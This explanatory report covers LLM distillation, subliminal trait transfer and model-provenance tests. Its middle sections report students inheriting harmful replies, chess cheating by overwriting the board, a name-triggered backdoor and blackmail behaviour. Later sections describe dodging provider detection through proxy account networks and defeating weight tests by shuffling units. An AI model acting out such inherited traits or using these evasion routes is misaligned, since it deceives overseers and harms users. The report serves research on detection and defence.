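Developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialised versions of the same model. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to damage what a model learned in another, so they train a separate specialist for each field and let all of them teach one student. Xiaomi introduced the method in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared it with the alternatives:

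1. They fine-tuned a base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on examples from mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.
2. They made a copy for each field and trained it with reinforcement learning in that field only. These were the teachers.
3. They went back to the model from the first step and used it as the student. For each prompt, the student wrote an answer, and the teacher for that field scored every token.

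They measured how much of the distance between the student's starting score s₀ and the specialist's score s_T each method covered:

(s − s₀) / (s_T − s₀)

A result of 1 means that the combined model is as good as the specialists in their own fields.

| Method | Average over three fields |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from several teachers | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields at once | 0.88 |
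| Merging by adding the specialists' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' text | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

The lead over the second method is uncertain. About three-fifths of it comes from software engineering, where the scores were 50.4 and 48.8 percent. That is a difference of eight tasks on a benchmark of 500, and each model was tested only once. However, the method used far less data than reinforcement learning on all fields at once. It also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat its specialist teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

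Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how widely distillation has spread. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra both learned from specialist teachers, more than ten of them in NVIDIA's case. GLM-5 learned from an earlier checkpoint, which restored abilities that later training had damaged. Cursor used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher, training the model without a hint in its prompt to match the same model with the hint. In most of these cases, the teacher is about as large as the student and is useful because it has specialised or has better information.

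A stronger teacher from outside the student's model family can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist they had used as a teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student started at 54.5 percent on AIME 2026 and reached 65.3 percent with the specialist, but fell to 51.6 percent with the larger teacher. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4 percent. At the start, the larger teacher's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, so training penalized most of what the student wrote.

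*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible patterns of reasoning for distillation to work. Even a teacher that scores higher than the student must also be able to do something the student has not already met in training.

### What weights give a distiller

Distilling from a closed model is harder, because its developer decides which outputs a customer can see.

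| | Published weights | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Text | As much as the distiller can compute | As much as the provider sells |
| Reasoning traces | Complete | Usually hidden or summarised |
| Token probabilities | For the whole vocabulary | None, or only for a few likely tokens |
| Scores for the student's own text | Yes | Generally no |
| Further training of the teacher | Yes | Only what the provider offers |

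Interconnects argues that distillation in the original sense is impossible with closed models, and that what people call distillation from these models is better described as training on synthetic data. The missing reasoning traces are also a serious obstacle, because a student model trained only on the final answer to a competition problem learns little about how to solve the next one.

Money is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the price of a million output tokens as $15 for K3 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, that much text would cost about $60,000 from K3 and $120,000 from Sol, although Sol's text would not include the model's full reasoning. The main closed services have also long forbidden customers to train competing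 models on their outputs, but the K3 licence has no such rule.

Few distillers use all the probabilities that the weights provide. At two bytes each, K3's 160,000 probabilities take up 320 kilobytes per token, so saving them for 4 billion tokens would take

4 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10⁵ bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1.3 petabytes, about 800 times the size of K3's weight files. Keeping only the 64 most likely tokens reduces this to about 1.5 terabytes. On-policy distillation can manage with even less. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes seven specialist teachers that each returned one number per token, the log-probability of the token the student had written. A closed service that scored text supplied by its customers would therefore give away enough for on-policy distillation, even if it never showed the other probabilities.

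These methods are simplest when both models have the same tokenizer. Suppose the teacher splits "distillation" into "distill" and "ation", and the student splits it into "dist" and "illation". A distiller cannot directly compare the teacher's probability for "distill" with the student's for "dist". Multiplying the probabilities within each word makes them comparable, but gives one score per word instead of one per token. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) aims to make on-policy distillation work between model families. Training on the teacher's text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split any text in its own way.

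Differences in reasoning style can also make distillation less effective. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026) compared two teachers for the same student in an early experiment. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the stronger model, but the student learned more from a Nemotron model. The paper suggests that the gap between Kimi and the student was too large, and notes that Kimi had a different tokenizer and reasoning format. Anyone distilling K3 into a small Qwen or Llama model may have the same problem, and might get better results by training on K3's text than on its probabilities.

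### How much distillation contributes

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation from other companies' models contributes less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says developers use it mainly in supervised fine-tuning, to get reasoning started. The datasets contain on the order of a million prompts, and good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. Developers then go through a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning, which contributes more to the final performance than it once did. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, as makers of open datasets found when they tried to switch to newer models. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark.

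Ben Thompson, the author of Stratechery, argued that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert replied that the strongest closed models are too expensive to use in that way and that model graders are too unreliable to give a big improvement. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have learned from it. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suspects that K3 did learn from Fable, but says distillation does not come close to fully explaining K3's capabilities. Neither has direct evidence about K3's training data.

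There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without a teacher's traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had been trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, which weakens this evidence. It therefore repeated the experiment with a small Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. That model's score rose to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Beren cites R1-Zero in arguing that Chinese developers would lose little if they were cut off from American models, because distilled text only gives reinforcement learning a convenient starting point.

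Epoch AI considers distillation more effective, estimating with little confidence that it lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. Models distilled from R1 needed far less pretraining than ordinary models to reach the same mathematics scores, and several times less to reach the same GPQA scores. The fully open Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because Olmo 3's developers had made other improvements. It also warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

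These estimates conflict less than they seem to because Epoch measures how much computation a developer saves, while Lambert measures how much of the final performance comes from distillation. A short stage of training on a teacher's text could save months of trial and error but contribute little to the final score. Epoch also relies heavily on models trained on R1's outputs, which date from before developers expanded reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimates that the student would have needed five times as many prompts to gain another ten points, which fits Lambert's view that training on a teacher's text soon reaches its limits.

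Distillation within a company is becoming more common. K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all depend on it to combine their specialist models. The teachers are the developer's own models, so cutting off access to closed American models would not affect this stage.

Open weights also make restrictions on access to closed models less important. Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson's complaint that American developers of open-weight models must obey the closed companies' terms and so "end up distilling the distillation" by learning from Chinese models. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because a distiller can modify them. Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American open-weight models. Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, used answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the instruction-following examples in their experiment.

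## Traits a student model picks up without seeing them in the data

A student model may pick up more than its teacher's skill at mathematics, even if the distiller throws out every answer that shows anything else. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire its teacher's preferences from lists of numbers alone, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

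### The experiment with owls

The usual experiment has four steps, which *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats with Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. It begins: "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
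3. They discard every reply that refers to the trait. With number lists, they usually discard anything that is not a number in the right format.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and replies, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.

The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, wording the question in many different ways. They also train a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher that has no favourite, to measure how much of any change comes from simply training on numbers.

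Cloud's team used GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The team removed numbers with negative associations from the teacher's lists, but the student still produced harmful replies. One of these replies, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, is the headline of a news report by Hughes.

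Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, measured how far another kind of bad conduct, cheating at chess, passes from teacher to student through number sequences. They steered a Qwen teacher to cheat, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students that trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for the control students. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position in a sequence, which gave them more information than the numbers alone.

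### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes a small training step towards some behaviour. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, that step generally moves it closer to the behaviour and, to a first approximation, cannot move it away.

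The argument is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after its step. The matrix J lists how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

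δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this by the teacher's step shows whether the two point the same way:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the data differ. If the teacher's step was a gradient step that lowered some loss L, so that Δ = −ε∇L, the student's step changes the same loss by

∇L · δ = −(η/ε) ‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0

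L can measure anything, including how rarely the model names owls, even though J comes from data about something else.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its number score is a + b and its owl score is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. This raises a and b equally until each is 0.5, so its owl score also rises to 0.5. In a model with different starting weights, raising a might lower the owl score, and the same data would then make that student like owls less.

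The theorem covers only the first small step of training and sets no minimum for the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher had only a system prompt.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied how a student picks up a trait over a whole training run. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no meaning. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The gradients for copying and for recognising digits were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). But the similarity was positive on 78 percent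 of steps, and the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the part of each step that the two gradients shared, digit accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

A student does not always pick up its teacher's traits, even when both start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students with the same starting weights to copy the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits only. A very small fully connected student picked up about 41 percent of the confusion. Two convolutional students, a type of network designed for images, picked up essentially none, because their outputs on digits hardly depended on the changes that caused the confusion.

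### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model trained on its numbers. It should have passed if the numbers contained a code for owls that any model could learn. Shuffling the numbers across replies also sharply reduced the transfer, so the individual numbers were not enough to carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains both results by supposing that accidental structures in a model's weights link a bias to particular shifts in the numbers, and that a student picks up the bias from those shifts only if it has the same structures.

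Later experiments found weak transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student, and measured how far those students were above their own controls.

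| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also required training for so long that the students' general language ability declined.

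Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when they used on-policy distillation. The teacher's probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names. In a related test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left those names out of the loss. The student's text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities could still favour its name.

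Another apparent exception is phantom transfer, in which a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions pass a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to models of other families, even after an AI judge has removed suspicious answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and AI judges can often spot. Phantom transfer therefore probably relies on meaning that the filter missed, unlike transfer through number lists.

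### What carries the trait

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed an early explanation for this transfer in 2025. A model's output layer has too few dimensions to keep all its tokens apart, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated numbers. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, showed that the transfer does not need this link between tokens. They traced it to a few positions where teachers with different favourites would write different tokens. When they left those positions out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared.

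*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what the student learns from such tokens. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, much as a steering vector would, and training on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, students trained on its numbers no longer picked up the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. On this account, the prompted teacher is also closer to the case the theorem covers, because adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as a small change to the model's parameters.

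It is less clear how often the effect occurs in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and concluded that it was a fragile by-product of training small adapters. Feng and colleagues also saw almost no transfer under full fine-tuning with 25,800 number lists. The student named cats 3 percent of the time, against 87 percent for a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce, and many people who build on open models use LoRA.

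The traits can also be more complicated than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a simple backdoor by training it to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on number sequences and again with the teacher's probabilities, answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another test, the students saw only the teacher's text. Training on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at counting them from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

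### Traits that are visible in the data

Most traits that a student inherits through distillation are visible in its training data. A student that trains on refusals learns to refuse, and one that trains on replies naming Google as its maker may say that Google made it. Filtering out such examples can often remove the trait. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a Qwen base model on answers by Google's Gemma. After Conmy deleted every answer containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and repeated the training, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma. It still inherited Gemma's tendency to write distressed replies when users kept telling it that it was wrong.

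Conmy also measured how much political censorship a student model inherits from its teacher. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44 percent of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from a different family.

| Training data for the Llama student | Facts denied |
|---|---|
| None | About 1% |
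| Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, without those on sensitive Chinese subjects | About 35% |
| Qwen's answers to the general prompts and to 660 about China | 48% |
| Qwen's answers to the general prompts, and Gemma's honest answers to the 660 | About 5% |

A distiller who read the 660 answers about China could have predicted their effect. The second row is more surprising. The filter found only 4 sensitive prompts among the 20,000, so nearly all of the denial came from answers on other topics. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely cause because the two models have different bases. Conmy mentions that more general political content may be responsible.

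In this case, supplying honest answers worked far better than deleting dishonest ones. Replacement also worked better than deletion for another student, which had learned from Gemma to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Deleting the role-play prompts from its training data left its blackmail rate at about 26 percent, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's cut the rate to 8.7 percent.

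### Checking the data and the student

Someone who suspects a particular trait can test a dataset with the weights of the model that wrote it. For each prompt x and reply y, they calculate how much an instruction s, such as "You love owls", raises the log-probability of the reply:

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

An average clearly above zero, and above the average for comparable data from an unbiased teacher, would be evidence of the trait. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait usually made it better at predicting numbers that a copy with the trait had written. Finding a trait nobody suspects is harder. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers such a trait from the data by optimising a prompt, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also uses optimised text to describe these effects.

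An odd-looking dataset does not prove that a student trained on it will pick up a trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a simple word-count classifier separated a biased teacher's plans from the original model's without error. But control teachers wrote in the same style as the biased one, and in one of the main settings their students behaved almost normally. Sometimes there is no teacher's text to inspect. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass from a judge model to a student that trains only on its own answers and the judge's scores.

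Testing the finished student avoids these difficulties, provided the test resembles the training. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves using Qwen's default system prompt. It named wolves 50.4 percent of the time with that prompt and 12.9 percent with an empty one, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. Direct questions can also miss a trait. When asked for their favourite animal, many of the students trained by Feng and colleagues answered "Qwen", but they kept mentioning the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions.

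Attempts to prevent the transfer have had mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts is usually enough to suppress it. Liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to its original ones early in training and then gradually relaxes that constraint, had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55 to 49 percent. Feng and colleagues found that penalising large changes to the weights strengthened the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes limiting the student's movement along the direction of the trait itself, which requires knowing what the trait is.

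### Why open weights often meet the condition

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher and a student with different base models, but open-weight development makes a shared base common. Many public Qwen derivatives start from the same few releases. If one developer fine-tunes a Qwen model and publishes data the model generated, someone else can easily train another copy of the same release on that data. Teachers and students also share a base when developers use distillation to merge specialist versions of one model. K3 and a small Llama model have different bases, so when one is distilled into the other, traits that are visible in the data are the greater concern.

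Traits can pass through more than one generation of student models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain. A dataset's label may identify the model that wrote it but not the models that one learned from.

Published weights also let a builder test a dataset directly before using it. The builder has the unmodified base model answer the dataset's prompts, trains one copy of the base on the dataset and another on the base model's answers, and compares the two students. The result applies only to that base and those training settings. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, data that passed on almost nothing to a fully fine-tuned student made a LoRA student name cats 87 percent of the time.

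## Whether a model's origins can be proved

The evidence that one model was made from another depends on how it was made. If a company copies or fine-tunes an existing model's weights, the numbers in the new file resemble those in the old one, and anyone who has both files can measure the resemblance. If the company instead distils the model by training a new one on its output text, the old model affects the new weights only through that text, and the best evidence is often in the records of the service that supplied it.

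### Copied and fine-tuned weights

If two weight files are identical, matching checksums are enough to show it, without a statistical test. Fine-tuning changes the checksum but usually changes each weight only slightly. Two models that started from different random weights have little in common weight by weight, even if they were trained on the same text and behave alike.

Each layer of a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps units 17 and 403 in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the model's outputs stay the same. The random starting weights largely determine what each unit computes after training. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to unit 17 in a model trained independently, but it closely resembles unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy.

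Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, for example by averaging the correlation between unit 1 in each model, unit 2 in each model, and so on. Call the result s₀.
2. The tester shuffles the first model's units at random, without changing what the model computes, and measures the similarity again. This happens T times.
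3. The p-value is

   p = (1 + number of shuffles with similarity at least s₀) / (T + 1)

If the models started independently, the original order is another random order, so s₀ is equally likely to take any rank. With 999 shuffles, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. That chance doesn't depend on either model's training data, so a company cannot explain a match by saying that both models were trained on the same web pages. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair.

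Someone can defeat this test by shuffling a copy's units before publishing it, so Zhu and colleagues devised a second one. In many language models, each unit in certain blocks has two sets of incoming weights. The tester runs both models on the same text and pairs units in one model with units in the other, first using the activations from one set of weights and then those from the other set. If the models share an ancestor, the two pairings largely agree. Shuffling doesn't change this because it moves both sets of weights together. The test also works on models of different sizes. Meta initialized Llama 3.2 3B with parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which parts. It doesn't give an exact p-value, although its results behaved like one in experiments.

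Both tests need the weights of both models. Cursor did not publish the weights of Composer 2, so the users who discovered its base model had to rely on leftover references to Kimi.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies had published their weights. HonestAGI used a cruder comparison than Zhu and colleagues. For each layer, it calculated the standard deviation σ of the weights in the attention matrices, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. It then correlated the two models' values across all L layers:

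r = corr((σ₁ᴬ, …, σ_Lᴬ), (σ₁ᴮ, …, σ_Lᴮ))

The result for Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. HonestAGI considered this far too high for a coincidence.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model. It said that it had developed Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Pangu's developers also objected to the method, which by their calculation gives a score of 0.87 for Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, two models from different companies.

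That objection is a good one. A correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how unrelated models score, and each model contributes only a few dozen numbers per type of matrix. Models with similar architectures may show similar trends from the first layer to the last. The standard deviation also ignores the order of the units, the feature that best separates a copy from an independent model. A high score for another pair would show only that the measure is a poor way to decide, and would not clear Huawei.

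An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu also alleged that colleagues had built models from Qwen. Outsiders can check whether the published weights share an ancestor, though not what happened inside the company. A test that matches individual units would give either side much stronger evidence than HonestAGI's correlation.

### Anthropic's service logs

This kind of weight comparison cannot detect distillation, because the student model has its own starting weights. If Anthropic compared Claude's private weights with K3's, the models would probably look independent whether or not Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's text.

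Accusations of distillation rely mostly on records of who used a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbade this use.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence of who was responsible |
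|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

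Anthropic also used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It did not base any of the three attributions on a model's weights. It recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

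These details would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine the logs, but Anthropic published only a summary. The company also has a commercial interest in the issue and uses its account to argue for export controls on chips. Its counts depend on how well it could identify distillation requests. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

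Anthropic's logs also cover only activity on its own servers, so they can show that a company collected text, but not how much the company kept or which model it trained with that text. For comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to make its six distilled R1 models. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, and the 3.4 million attributed to Moonshot are more than four times that number.

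Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

Anthropic's February account cannot show where K3 came from, because it predates both K3 and Fable 5, the Claude model that Moonshot was later accused of distilling. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He also claimed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

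Kratsios did not publish the information behind his statement. It cannot have come from K3's published weights, because Moonshot released those five days later. An investigator would learn about an internal platform from logs or intelligence, and no test of a model would reveal it.

Asia Times quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling Fox Business, "We are finding watermarks of our US large language models (LLMs)" on many Chinese models. If he meant watermarks in the technical sense, they would be evidence of origin in the models' output. He may have used the word loosely, for instance to describe a model that calls itself Claude. In the quoted remarks, he does not name K3 or mention a test and its error rate.

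OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from his company's GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE published its report on 23 July, but Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had ridiculed the charge. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a new frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American claims "entirely unfounded".

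China's Ministry of Commerce followed with a longer denial, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejects the accusation while describing distillation as common practice in both countries. These positions are compatible, but the claim that distillation is common does not support the denial.

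### Whether Moonshot had time

Some American researchers shared Xia's doubt. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, so Moonshot could not have collected the data, trained a model and released it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert also doubted the timing, and argued that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its output.

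The date of 1 July is wrong as a first release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this sequence:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5.
- On 12 June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored access.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July (Xia's date is a day early). Fable had first appeared 37 days earlier and had been available for about 18 of those days, three in June and 15 in July.

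Three days could have been enough to collect a useful dataset. Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1 was about 4 billion tokens. Collecting that many in three days means

4 × 10⁹ ÷ (3 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 15,400 tokens per second

or about 310 requests running at once, if each produces 50 tokens a second. Anthropic says Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts in its earlier campaign, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that a company with such a network would not need long to prepare.

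Training on the data would not take long either. With the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, one pass over 4 billion tokens takes

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

which is about a four-thousandth of the pretraining computation if K3 learned from as many tokens as K2. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the text and test the result.

The timing is therefore a good objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, because K3's pretraining and most of its reinforcement learning must have started before Fable existed. It doesn't rule out a short stage of fine-tuning on Fable's text in June or July, which Kratsios's phrase "for the development of" is broad enough to cover. But the calculation shows only that this was possible, and such a short stage would explain little of K3's overall ability.

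In September, after the weights had come out, three US agencies made a more formal accusation in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted.

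The advisory's executive summary links DeepSeek's campaigns to R1 and V3, and Alibaba's to the Qwen family. It accuses Moonshot of distillation but does not name a model Moonshot trained that way. Investigators again find the methods it describes, such as resold access and premium subscriptions shared among developers, in account records. The summary also claims that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Request records alone cannot establish that, because they do not show how much the text obtained improved a model.

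### Finding the teacher from the student

Published weights do allow a direct test for distillation, at least in simple cases. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, adapted the membership test that compares a model's loss on a text with a reference model's loss. They test whole sets of answers from possible teachers instead of one text:

1. The auditor chooses a suspected student S, several candidate teachers and a reference model R, ideally an earlier checkpoint from the same family as S.
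2. Each candidate teacher answers the same public prompts. The auditor doesn't need the prompts that the student trained on.
3. For the answer y from a teacher to a prompt x, the auditor calculates

   f = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

   where ℓ is a model's average negative log-probability per token.
4. The auditor compares the scores across all prompts. The likeliest teacher is the one whose answers became most predictable between R and S.

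As in the membership test, the reference corrects for text that any model can easily predict. Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference also corrects for tendencies the model family had before the training in question.

Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on students they had trained themselves. They fine-tuned four small models, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the 19 students that improved. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Raw likelihood, without the reference, never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen or GPT-OSS.

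In one experiment, the method identified each of the three teachers after students had trained on only 32 examples. It also worked when the student had trained on mathematics and the auditor used programming prompts. When unusual instructions had changed the teacher's style, the method identified only half of those students' teachers. That rose to three of four when the auditor showed the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing.

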